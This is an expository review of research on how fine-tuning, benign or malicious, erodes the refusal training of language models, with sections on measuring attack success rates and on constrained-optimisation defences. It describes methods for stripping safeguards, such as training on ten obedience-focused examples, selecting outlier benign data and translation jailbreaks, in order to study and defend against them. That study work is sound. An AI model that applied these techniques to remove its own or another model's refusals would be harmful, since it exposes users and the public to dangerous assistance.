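# Safety fine-tuning as an optimisation problem, and what follows for harmful fine-tuning risk

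## What do safety training and later fine-tuning do to a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies that build chat models, such as OpenAI and Meta, train them to answer questions but to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware. Other people then often train the finished model further on their own data, for example to draft contracts or answer customers in the house style. This later step, usually called fine-tuning, can weaken the refusals even when the new data are harmless, and a person who wants to remove the refusals can often do so with further training.

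Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Some blame poor training settings, while others point to a real conflict between helpfulness and refusal, the choice of data, or the geometry of the weights. Weighing these explanations requires knowing how fine-tuning changes the weights and how to tell whether a model still refuses.

### From raw text to refusals

A language model is first pretrained on a vast body of text. At each point in the text, training adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data, the code and the intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can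 continue almost any passage but does not consistently answer questions. It continues a harmful question as it would any other passage.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant in several further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers token by token, much as it did with raw text. In preference training, each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a worse one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to imitate people's comparisons, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers can drop the reward model when a rule can check answers, for example by testing whether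 the answer to a maths problem is right. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts went into a model's training, describes this variant as reinforcement learning with a fixed verifier in place of the reward model.

Models learn to refuse in the same stages, from a small share of the data. For the smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report that about 90,000 of the 2.27 million supervised examples (4%) and about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference pairs (6%) concern safety. The reinforcement learning data used afterwards cover maths, code, instruction following and general chat, and have no safety category.

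Meta's report on an earlier family of models, *Llama 2* (2023), shows how a developer makes such examples. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, then wrote the safe answers the model should have given. After collecting a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to preference training with a reward model dedicated to safety. One test prompt was a request for a scam email to get 10,000 dollars from the recipient. An early version of the chat model wrote the email in the voice of a robbed traveller, while a later version declined and explained why.

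In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 answered unsafely after different stages of training. They gave its published versions the harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set and had another model judge the answers. The base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time, and the chat version did so 3.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the rate again, and it was 3.9% for the finished chat model. On a second test set, AILuminate, the corresponding rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have produced most of the improvement in safety, and the developer's own later stages, which aimed mostly at other skills, reversed a little of it.

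### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Whoever fine-tunes a model starts from its finished weights and supplies new examples, each a prompt x with the answer y that the model ought to produce. A loss function measures how badly the model currently predicts those answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, use the standard one, which in slightly simplified form is

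loss(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ is all the weights, p is the probability that the model with those weights gives to the answer, and the sum covers only the new examples. An answer with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss climbs fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

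θ ← θ − η ∇loss(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. It is tiny for language models. For example, the main experiments in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) use 0.00002. Most practitioners use a refinement of this rule, such as AdamW, which also scales the step separately for each weight.

Computing the gradient over every example before each step would be slow, so trainers estimate it from a small group of examples, called a batch. Larger batches give steadier estimates. If a large batch does not fit in memory, trainers can get much the same effect through gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before moving the weights. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Kim and colleagues fine-tune on about 14,400 examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions with answers. An epoch on this data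 takes 1,800 steps at a batch size of 8, but only 225 at a batch size of 64 or at a batch size of 8 with accumulation over eight batches. Two runs of three epochs can therefore move the weights by very different amounts.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory and confines the change to a small set of directions.

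Anyone who can download a model's weights can choose all of these settings, but when Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, they could control only the number of epochs. A developer with a large budget can search for good values. For example, Ettinger and colleagues ran the supervised stage of their reasoning models for two epochs at a range of learning rates, compared the results on a set of tests, and merged two of the candidates.

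The phrase "safety fine-tuning" has two meanings in this literature. In *Llama 2*, it means the developer's training of a model to refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues use it for teaching an already safe model a new task "while maintaining its original safety standards". Both matter here, but the main question concerns the second. From here on, *safety training* means the developer's original refusal training, *downstream fine-tuning* means any later training on a new task or dataset, and *safety-preserving fine-tuning* means downstream fine-tuning designed to preserve the refusals. *Safety erosion* is a drop in refusals of harmful requests after downstream fine-tuning.

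### Benign, mixed and malicious fine-tuning

Downstream fine-tuning varies in what the data contain and what the trainer wants, and the two don't always match. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the case of a fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads examples and the provider trains and hosts the model. It describes the upload by p, the share of examples that are harmful, which are typically harmful requests paired with answers that comply. It calls the fine-tuning benign when p = 0. When p is above zero the data are mixed, which can happen by accident, since a firm may train on its own chat logs without having read them. Huang and colleagues think the accidental case is more common, though they still class such customers as "unintentional attackers". Fine-tuning is malicious when the trainer wants a model that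 complies with harmful requests, and p may then be anything up to 1.

Fine-tuning may also make a model comply with harmful requests when the dataset contains no harmful examples. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no toxic content, designed to make the model put obedience to the user before everything else. After training on these, both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo would comply with almost any harmful instruction. A filter that looks for harmful text would miss such a dataset. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a benign dataset as one with no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal, and the ten obedience examples would meet that definition as written. So it seems better to call fine-tuning benign only when the data are harmless and the trainer has no harmful aim.

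Much of the research uses "harmful fine-tuning" only for data that contain harmful examples, although Huang and colleagues count data with no harmful examples (p = 0) as a special case. The broader term *harmful fine-tuning risk* covers any way that fine-tuning, accidentally or deliberately, makes a model more likely to help with harm.

### How researchers measure refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). A tester gives the model a set of harmful prompts, a grader marks each answer 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and the ASR is the average mark. Graders differ a good deal. The term comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, but it is also used when there is no attack. The test set of Qi and colleagues has 330 prompts, thirty for each of eleven categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses.

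Keyword matching is the scoring method that takes the least computation. *GuidedBench* (2025), a study of why jailbreak evaluations disagree, describes the rule that an attack counts as failed if the answer contains any phrase from a fixed list, and as successful otherwise. Qi and colleagues use a list of 49 phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "As an".

Keyword matching counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase, and as a successful attack otherwise. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how to fold a paper aeroplane. An answer that begins "I'm sorry, this will be rather long" and then gives every fold counts as a refusal, because "I'm sorry" is a listed phrase. An answer that only remarks that people once made paper from rags counts as a successful attack, even though it doesn't explain how to fold anything.

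Both errors occur in practice. Qi and colleagues show a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo giving advice on smuggling, which keyword matching passed as safe because it contained the word "illegal". In another of their examples, the model was asked for an article linking vaccines to autism and wrote one that found no link, but keyword matching counted it as harmful. No fixed correction would convert keyword-matching scores into those of a judge model, because the gap between them changes direction. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, keyword matching gave a lower ASR than the judge (77% against 89%), but after one epoch on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, it gave a higher one (45% against 32%).

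That judge was GPT-4, which received the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and returned a score from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model carries out the request without reservation). Qi and colleagues count only 5s as harmful, and Kim and colleagues also treat anything below 5 as safe. This is lenient, since an answer that scores 4 contains explicitly prohibited content, and it may explain part of the gap on Alpaca. To check the judge, four of the authors scored 400 answers themselves. Agreement on the five-point scale was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.539 (0 is agreement by chance, 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.792 when they asked only whether an answer was harmful, with the threshold at 3. This supports using GPT-4 as the judge, but gives somewhat less support to a harmfulness rate that counts only 5s.

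Some studies report the average judge score instead of a rate, which can mislead. A model that refuses cleanly 85% of the time and complies fully the other 15% can average 1.6, but so can a model that never complies and responds to 60% of prompts with a vague warning that scores 2.

StrongREJECT, a grader that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built, scores how much an answer would help the person asking. A judge model decides whether the answer refuses (r = 1) or does not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

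score = (1 − r) × (s + c) / 2

The apologetic paper-aeroplane answer would score close to 1 and the remark about rags close to 0. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, matching refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.484 on the 0-to-1 scale, and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012. However, these were answers to jailbreak prompts, and Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to lower the quality of a model's answers. Qi and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models still wrote coherent and usable answers, so matching refusal phrases probably overstates harm less for fine-tuned models.

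Two ways of scoring the same jailbreak can give very different success rates. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak that translates the request into another language. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by keyword matching, but 2.7% when scored by a judge following StrongREJECT's instructions. Of the 50 final answers they read from one of the models, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

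The number of attempts also affects the attack success rate, because chat models usually pick their words with some randomness. Qi and colleagues switched the randomness off. Nguyen and colleagues left it at a common default and gave a Llama 2 chat model each of 50 requests 100 times, with no jailbreak. The StrongREJECT-style judge counted half of the requests as successes. A model that refuses once may still comply on another try, so two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of tries.

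Models that write out their reasoning before answering are also harder to judge, because they can write harmful reasoning and then politely refuse. Latif and colleagues therefore evaluate the reasoning and the final answer separately. Such models sometimes never reach a final answer, which Latif and colleagues do not count as a refusal.

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so testers also check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Meta tested *Llama 2* on 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. The version trained on the most safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a far larger share of these 210.

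## Does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, but the measured loss ranges from nothing to more than 40 percentage points. Qi and colleagues reported the effect in 2023, after training two chat models for one epoch on popular datasets with no harmful demonstrations. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 5.5% of test prompts before training on Alpaca and 31.8% afterwards. With Dolly, the rate rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly, and from 0% to 18.8% with LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images.

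The Llama 2 runs used the officially recommended batch size and learning rate, so a customer who followed the instructions could have expected much the same result. Harmless data still did far less damage than a deliberate attack with a hundred harmful examples, which took the two models to 91.8% and 80.0%. Refusals weakened most consistently for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, perhaps because the original safety data covered those topics less well.

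Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training while it learns something else, or training for helpfulness might work directly against refusal. They could not distinguish between these causes with their experiments.

### Newer, larger and hosted models

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, using 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times and tested it on SORRY-Bench after every epoch. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in all four combinations, and over five epochs it either stayed high or kept rising. However, it is unclear which versions of the models were fine-tuned. The paper calls both instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained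 versions, which would have had little refusal training to lose.

The same Canadian group later found a milder effect in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that people who fine-tune in good faith keep whichever version of the model does best at the new task, so they used mostly datasets with checkable answers and tracked accuracy alongside safety. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for five epochs with LoRA. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common again. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been at the start.

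Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, sometimes had little effect on safety. The Llama 8B version with the best maths score got 68% of the test problems right, up from 46%, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. Qwen3 4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Only Llama 1B became less safe on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why longer training restored some of the lost safety, and Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery.

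Qwen3 8B was almost unchanged by the maths and science training, but its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1 when Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it on 5,000 Dolly examples. Their paper, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, used a reward model for safety to score the answers. The score fell by only about a point early in training, while the weights were changing quickly. Most of the drop came later, when they were changing more slowly. This is nearly the reverse of the maths and science experiments, where the harm came early. The experiments differed in both their data and their measure of safety, so it is hard to say which explains the contrast.

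Fine-tuning small models on professional data seems to weaken refusals less. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medical, legal or financial data and tested them on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. The attack success rate (ASR) for Google's Gemma-2 2B rose from 1.5% to 11.8% after training on medical data, but only to 2.2% after legal data and 4.3% after financial data. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 8.5% to between 10.2% and 13.3%. The average rise was 3.3 percentage points across these runs and others with misleading statements added to the data. A third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before this training.

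*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the damage from existing harmless datasets as comparatively modest in its experiments on Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It adds that content moderation flagged examples in some datasets that researchers have used as harmless, so some of the reported damage may come from data that were not entirely harmless.

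Larger models are not clearly better protected. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, trained several models on 100 random Alpaca examples. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 13.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and ended at 28.8% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that the 70-billion-parameter version could also lose refusals, but they had selected the harmless examples for the damage they do, so the result gives little idea of how an ordinary dataset would affect a large model.

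The evidence on hosted models is mixed. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly or Alpaca through OpenAI's service. After five epochs, it complied with fewer harmful requests than the original model. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards since the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, and the service's log recorded a check against the usage policies before the model was released. An outsider can't tell whether the model's own refusals survived the training or OpenAI repaired them. However, the harmful answers it still gave included insults and a threat of a kind that the original model had not produced.

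### Which harmless data do most damage?

Harmless datasets of the same size can have very different effects on refusals. He and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on sets of 100 Alpaca examples, all free of harmful content. A random set gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.0%, while the set that most resembled harmful examples gave 71.0%. A hundred harmful examples gave 65.8%. Many of the damaging Alpaca examples were lists or maths problems. In separate tests of these formats, 100 random list examples gave an ASR of 39.4% and 100 random maths examples gave 56.3%.

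He et al. base their explanation on gradient descent. Two examples with no words in common can still produce gradients that point in similar directions, so a training step that improves the model on one also improves it on the other. A shopping list and a set of instructions for a crime, for example, might both teach the model to start with "1." instead of an apology. He et al. also looked at representations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, and expected examples with similar representations to have similar effects in training.

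The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between the gradients of list examples and those of harmful examples was only 0.05, compared with 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples. These differences are in the expected direction but tiny. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by gradient similarity to harmful ones, the least similar did slightly more damage than the most similar (53.1% against 46.6%). The ranking worked once it also accounted for the examples' distance from safe answers. In GSM8K, the examples whose representations least resembled those of harmful examples did much more damage than those whose representations resembled them most. He and colleagues present their account as a conjecture, which seems right.

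Guan and colleagues argue that harmful answers are outliers for a model with safety training, meaning examples unlike those it has learned to produce. Harmless outliers might therefore push the weights in much the same direction. In their tests, fine-tuning the Llama 2 chat model on 100 outliers from Alpaca raised its average judge score from 1.18 to 3.47 on the five-point scale, about as much as openly harmful data did. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples gave a score of 1.13. Outliers also damaged safety when they made up only a small share of an ordinary dataset, so a dataset that looks safe on average could still make a model less safe.

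Part of this result was due to answer length. Guan and colleagues' first measure of outliers mostly favoured examples with very short answers. Training on those weakened refusals, but it also made the model's answers too short to be of much use. A corrected measure favoured longer answers, and training on the examples it selected did more damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar length bias in gradient-based scores, which tended to overstate the risk of short answers. They also object that studies of the most extreme examples reveal little about the bulk of a dataset, where most examples carry some intermediate risk.

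Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, put more weight on the original safety data. They turned a pretrained Llama 2 into a chat model several times, using different safety examples each time, and then fine-tuned the results on the same new tasks. Models whose safety examples resembled the new data had attack success rates up to 10.33% higher than those of models whose safety examples did not. On this account, a model that learned to refuse from a narrow range of data can easily stop refusing harmful requests when later training covers the same range. A strength of the experiment is that it changed the safety data directly, which users of finished models cannot do. But the effect is small compared with the gap between 13.0% and 71.0% that He and colleagues found by changing the new data.

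The two accounts also seem to conflict. According to He and colleagues, the damaging examples resemble harmful answers and differ from safe ones, while according to Hsiung and colleagues, they resemble the safety data, which consist of harmful requests with safe answers. Both could be true if the examples resemble harmful data in their answers and safety data in the topic or format of their requests, but neither paper tests this.

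Hsiung and colleagues also dispute the earlier explanation more directly. They found that a set of harmless examples that were very similar to one another did more damage than the set most like harmful data (56.3% against 40.7% for Alpaca, and 68.7% against 52.3% for Dolly). They infer that the model overfits, adapting so closely to a narrow kind of example that it loses other behaviours. This could explain why lists and maths do so much damage without any hidden similarity to harmful data. However, the set of similar Alpaca examples consisted of list questions, so that comparison cannot separate the effect of similarity between examples from the effect of lists.

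Fraser and colleagues came closer to finding a common cause by training Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, instead of the original answers. The training procedure was otherwise the same, but it damaged the model's safety far less. With Dolly, the model became slightly safer after one epoch, then ended a little less safe than it began. Fine-tuning itself therefore does not seem to be the main problem. New answers do more harm when their content or style differs from what the model would have written, even if they don't resemble anything harmful. This fits the idea of outliers fairly well.

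Safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained models to answer such requests, using only harmless answers, so the new answers differed especially sharply from the old ones. Like fine-tuning on harmful data, this training replaced refusals with answers, and the change spread beyond harmless requests. The models then complied with many harmful requests too.

Compliance did not always spread to other requests. The model initially refused similar shares of the requests in two datasets (94% and 91%), but after training the ASR was 5% for one and 69% for the other. The requests in the low-ASR dataset shared an obvious surface feature, which those in the other dataset lacked, and the model could apparently learn to answer requests with that feature while refusing others as before. The initial refusal rate also mattered. In another dataset without a shared feature,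 the model initially refused only 33% of the requests, and the ASR after training was 11%. These figures come from keyword matching and one training run per dataset, so only the large differences mean much.

If the same thing happens with refusals that arise in ordinary use, honest developers who try to fix over-refusal by training a model to answer harmless questions it wrongly refuses could also weaken the refusals they want to keep. But Wang, Hu and colleagues constructed their requests to provoke refusals, so it is unclear how often an ordinary dataset would have this effect.

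Similar experiments have begun on models that take sound as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three such models and four harmless datasets, and reports that jailbreak success rates rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers filtered the recordings using a measure of proximity, so this figure is closer to a worst case than to what a typical user should expect.

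### How much do the scores move on their own?

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Fraser and colleagues trained models on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random seed, the number that sets random elements of training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B after four epochs on Dolly, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied when they tested a single trained model repeatedly. Given the same request twice, one model first rebuked the user and then wrote xenophobic abuse. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased average harm for the Llama models but made no clear difference for Mistral.

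A gap of nine points is larger than many of the effects under discussion, and nearly three times the average rise that Paramkusham measured. Noise may be smaller for models that refuse almost everything, but Paramkusham's runs with the same settings differed by up to eight points. The jump from 0.3% to 16.1% in the Llama 2 experiment is harder to attribute to chance. If two datasets or two protective methods differ by five points, a single run of each is weak evidence for ranking them.

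Scoring mistakes can cause even larger errors. In the first version of his paper, Paramkusham reported that legal training had made Llama 3.2 1B's refusals collapse, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 70.2%. The model was refusing with curly apostrophes, as in "I can’t", but the scoring program matched only straight ones and missed these refusals. The corrected ASR was 10.2%.

Judge models also make mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the models began to answer harmful requests with single letters too. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these answers as unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. As a result, Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful answers appeared to rise from 6.8% to 35.8%. The choice of test prompts can also determine whether a model seems more or less safe after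 training. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on more plainly harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

All this makes it difficult to compare papers, even when they seem to report the same experiment. Three of them trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly and reported the average judge score from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Qi and colleagues | He and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
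|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.18 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | not tested | 1.6 | 1.13 |
| All of Alpaca | 1.79 | 2.5 | 1.38 |
| All of Dolly | 1.61 | 2.9 | 1.61 |

Some of the differences arise because He and colleagues used different test prompts and a GPT-3.5 judge, whereas the other two papers share a test set and a GPT-4 judge. But those two still report conflicting results for Alpaca. The papers also differ on whether 100 random examples do any harm, and both He and Guan used random examples as the baseline for their selected data. The selected sets did so much more damage that the main finding probably holds, but it would be unwise to read much into which selection method did better.

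Fine-tuning on harmless data commonly weakens refusals, and this is reasonably well settled. Different groups have found the effect in models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. It is still unclear how large the loss is for a typical user and whether it is general across models. Several newer models showed little or no lasting loss after ordinary fine-tuning, and most of the measurements come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Better evidence would come from fine-tuning old and new models of several sizes on the same data, several times each, and scoring them all with the same prompts and a judge that recognises nonsensical responses.

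## What optimisation problem does fine-tuning solve, and where is safety in it?

As an optimisation problem, ordinary fine-tuning is simply

minimise task loss(θ)

where the *task loss* is the model's loss on the new examples. Nothing in this formula refers to harmful requests. Kim, Kwak and colleagues write the problem this way and define the attack success rate (ASR) separately, on harmful prompts that play no part in training. They aim to lower the ASR while keeping performance on the task, but gradient descent works only on the task loss. That loss is the same for a model that refuses harmful requests and for one that complies, so long as both predict the new answers equally well. Whether refusals survive depends on the data, the starting weights and the path that training takes.

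### Adding safety to the problem

The most direct correction is to limit the ASR itself. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) states the problem as

minimise task loss(θ) subject to ASR(θ) ≤ ε

The condition after "subject to" is a constraint, and ε is the highest rate the trainer will accept. The weights that meet the constraint make up the *feasible set*, and the aim is to find the lowest task loss within it. Gradient descent can't use this constraint directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer's mark of 0 or 1 unchanged, so there is no slope to follow.

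Researchers therefore use a *safety loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts safe answers to a sample of harmful prompts. It changes smoothly with the weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, cap it relative to its value at the starting weights θ₀:

minimise task loss(θ) subject to safety loss(θ) ≤ safety loss(θ₀) + ε

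The original model always meets this cap, so the feasible set is never empty. But the cap also permits the original model's faults. If that model complied with a tenth of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model can do the same and still meet the cap.

A weighted penalty is easier to implement. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, start from a cap on the safety loss but then solve

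minimise task loss(θ) + λ × safety loss(θ)

with a weight λ that they choose in advance. The penalty rules nothing out, and a large enough gain on the task can pay for any loss of safety. It is related to the cap through the *Lagrange multiplier*, which is the rate at which the best achievable task loss falls as the trainer loosens the cap. If loosening the cap by 0.01 lets the task loss fall by 0.02, the multiplier is 2. When both losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), setting λ equal to the multiplier makes the solution of the capped problem a solution of the penalised one too.

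Because the losses of neural networks are not convex, there may be solutions that no value of λ selects. Suppose there are only three possible models. Model A has a task loss of 0 and a safety loss of 1, B has 0.6 for both, and C has a task loss of 1 and a safety loss of 0. All three are on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that no available model beats on one loss without doing worse on the other. A cap of 0.6 on the safety loss selects B, but no penalty does, because B has a lower total loss than A only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower total loss than C only if λ is below 0.67.

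Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove the same thing for a smooth problem with one variable. They recommend adjusting λ during training, raising it while the model breaks the constraint and lowering it when the model satisfies the constraint with a margin. In a small classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights landed on that target, but the adjustable weight did for 15 of 20 step sizes. They note that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

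Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a cap makes trainers more accountable, because raising the cap ε openly relaxes a requirement, while lowering the penalty weight λ can pass for routine tuning. However, they accept that a penalty may be better for a proxy with no clear threshold. The safety loss of a language model seems to be such a proxy, because nobody knows how large a rise makes a model dangerous.

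A trainer with no safety data can instead limit how far the weights move:

minimise task loss(θ) subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ r

Chen and colleagues show that the safety loss can then rise by at most r times the steepest rate at which it changes nearby. This bound is reassuring only if the safety loss changes slowly in every direction. In their experiments with Llama 2 7B, the distance limit preserved the earlier training well but hindered learning of the new task more than the penalty did. However, the "safety" data were general instructions with answers by GPT-4, so the results concern the retention of earlier training in general, not of refusals in particular.

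It is also possible to limit the change in what the model would write. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to an answer a. Suppose the original model refuses a request with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.05. If fine-tuning makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.49. If it raises the probability of refusal to 0.99, the divergence is 0.04, which is small but not zero. So a KL limit discourages improvements in safety as well as losses.

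*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the KL divergence from the original model on safety prompts as its safety loss. It argues that the ordinary loss uses only the words of one target refusal, while the original model's probabilities for all the other words contain more detailed information about safe behaviour. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), however, reports that when the training data included harmful examples, a weak KL limit on all tokens failed to preserve refusals and a strong one stopped the model from learning the task. Its method applies a stronger limit to the tokens that matter most for safety.

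### Limiting how often safety gets worse

A cap on the average safety loss can still allow serious failures on some prompts. Suppose a trainer has 100 harmful prompts and allows the average loss to rise by 0.2. The loss could stay the same for 90 of them and rise by 2 for each of the other ten. For those ten, the probability of the safe answer would drop to about a seventh of what it was.

In September 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, proposed limiting the share of prompts that get markedly worse. If Δᵢ is the rise in the safety loss on example i since the start of fine-tuning, the problem is

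minimise task loss(θ) subject to (share of examples with Δᵢ > τ) ≤ α

Here τ is the largest acceptable rise, and α is the largest share of examples that may exceed it. This condition is a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability of a failure. With τ at 0.1 and α at 5%, the ten damaged prompts in the example would violate the constraint.

A count of failures gives gradient descent no slope to follow, for the same reason as the ASR. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp, max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0), where β sets the steepness. The ramp is at least 1 for every example whose Δᵢ exceeds τ and never negative for the rest, so if its average is at most α, the true share of failures is too. Before each step, the method checks whether the ordinary task step would push this average towards its limit too quickly. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this, and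 otherwise it leaves the step unchanged. The check roughly doubles the time per step. It uses small batches of examples, so the model can still break the constraint.

In the main experiments, β is 10, τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The ramp is then 10Δᵢ for examples whose loss has risen and 0 for the others, so the constraint limits the average rise to 0.005, counting falls as zero. Meeting this limit guarantees the chance constraint, but it is still a limit on an average. It is a strict one, because improvements on some prompts can't offset deterioration on others. None of the seven rival defences used a plain cap on the average safety loss, so the experiments don't show that limiting the frequency of failures works better than a tight average cap.

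The method reduced harm, but it also reduced accuracy by an amount that depended on the task. The main experiments used three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, and half of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. When Qwen 3.5 4B was trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, it gave harmful answers to 54.6% of test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 34.0% with the constraint. Accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. On the maths problems of GSM8K, the constraint reduced the rate of harmful answers from 63.7% to 36.0%, but accuracy fell from 63.3% to 26.7%, slightly below the 28.0% that the original model scored before fine-tuning.

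Some of that loss in accuracy may have been avoidable. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the method from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* reached 62.3% accuracy in maths with 41.5% harmful answers, while the chance-constrained method reached 39.5% accuracy with 38.6% harmful answers. No run had less than 5% harmful data, so we can conclude little from these results about benign fine-tuning.

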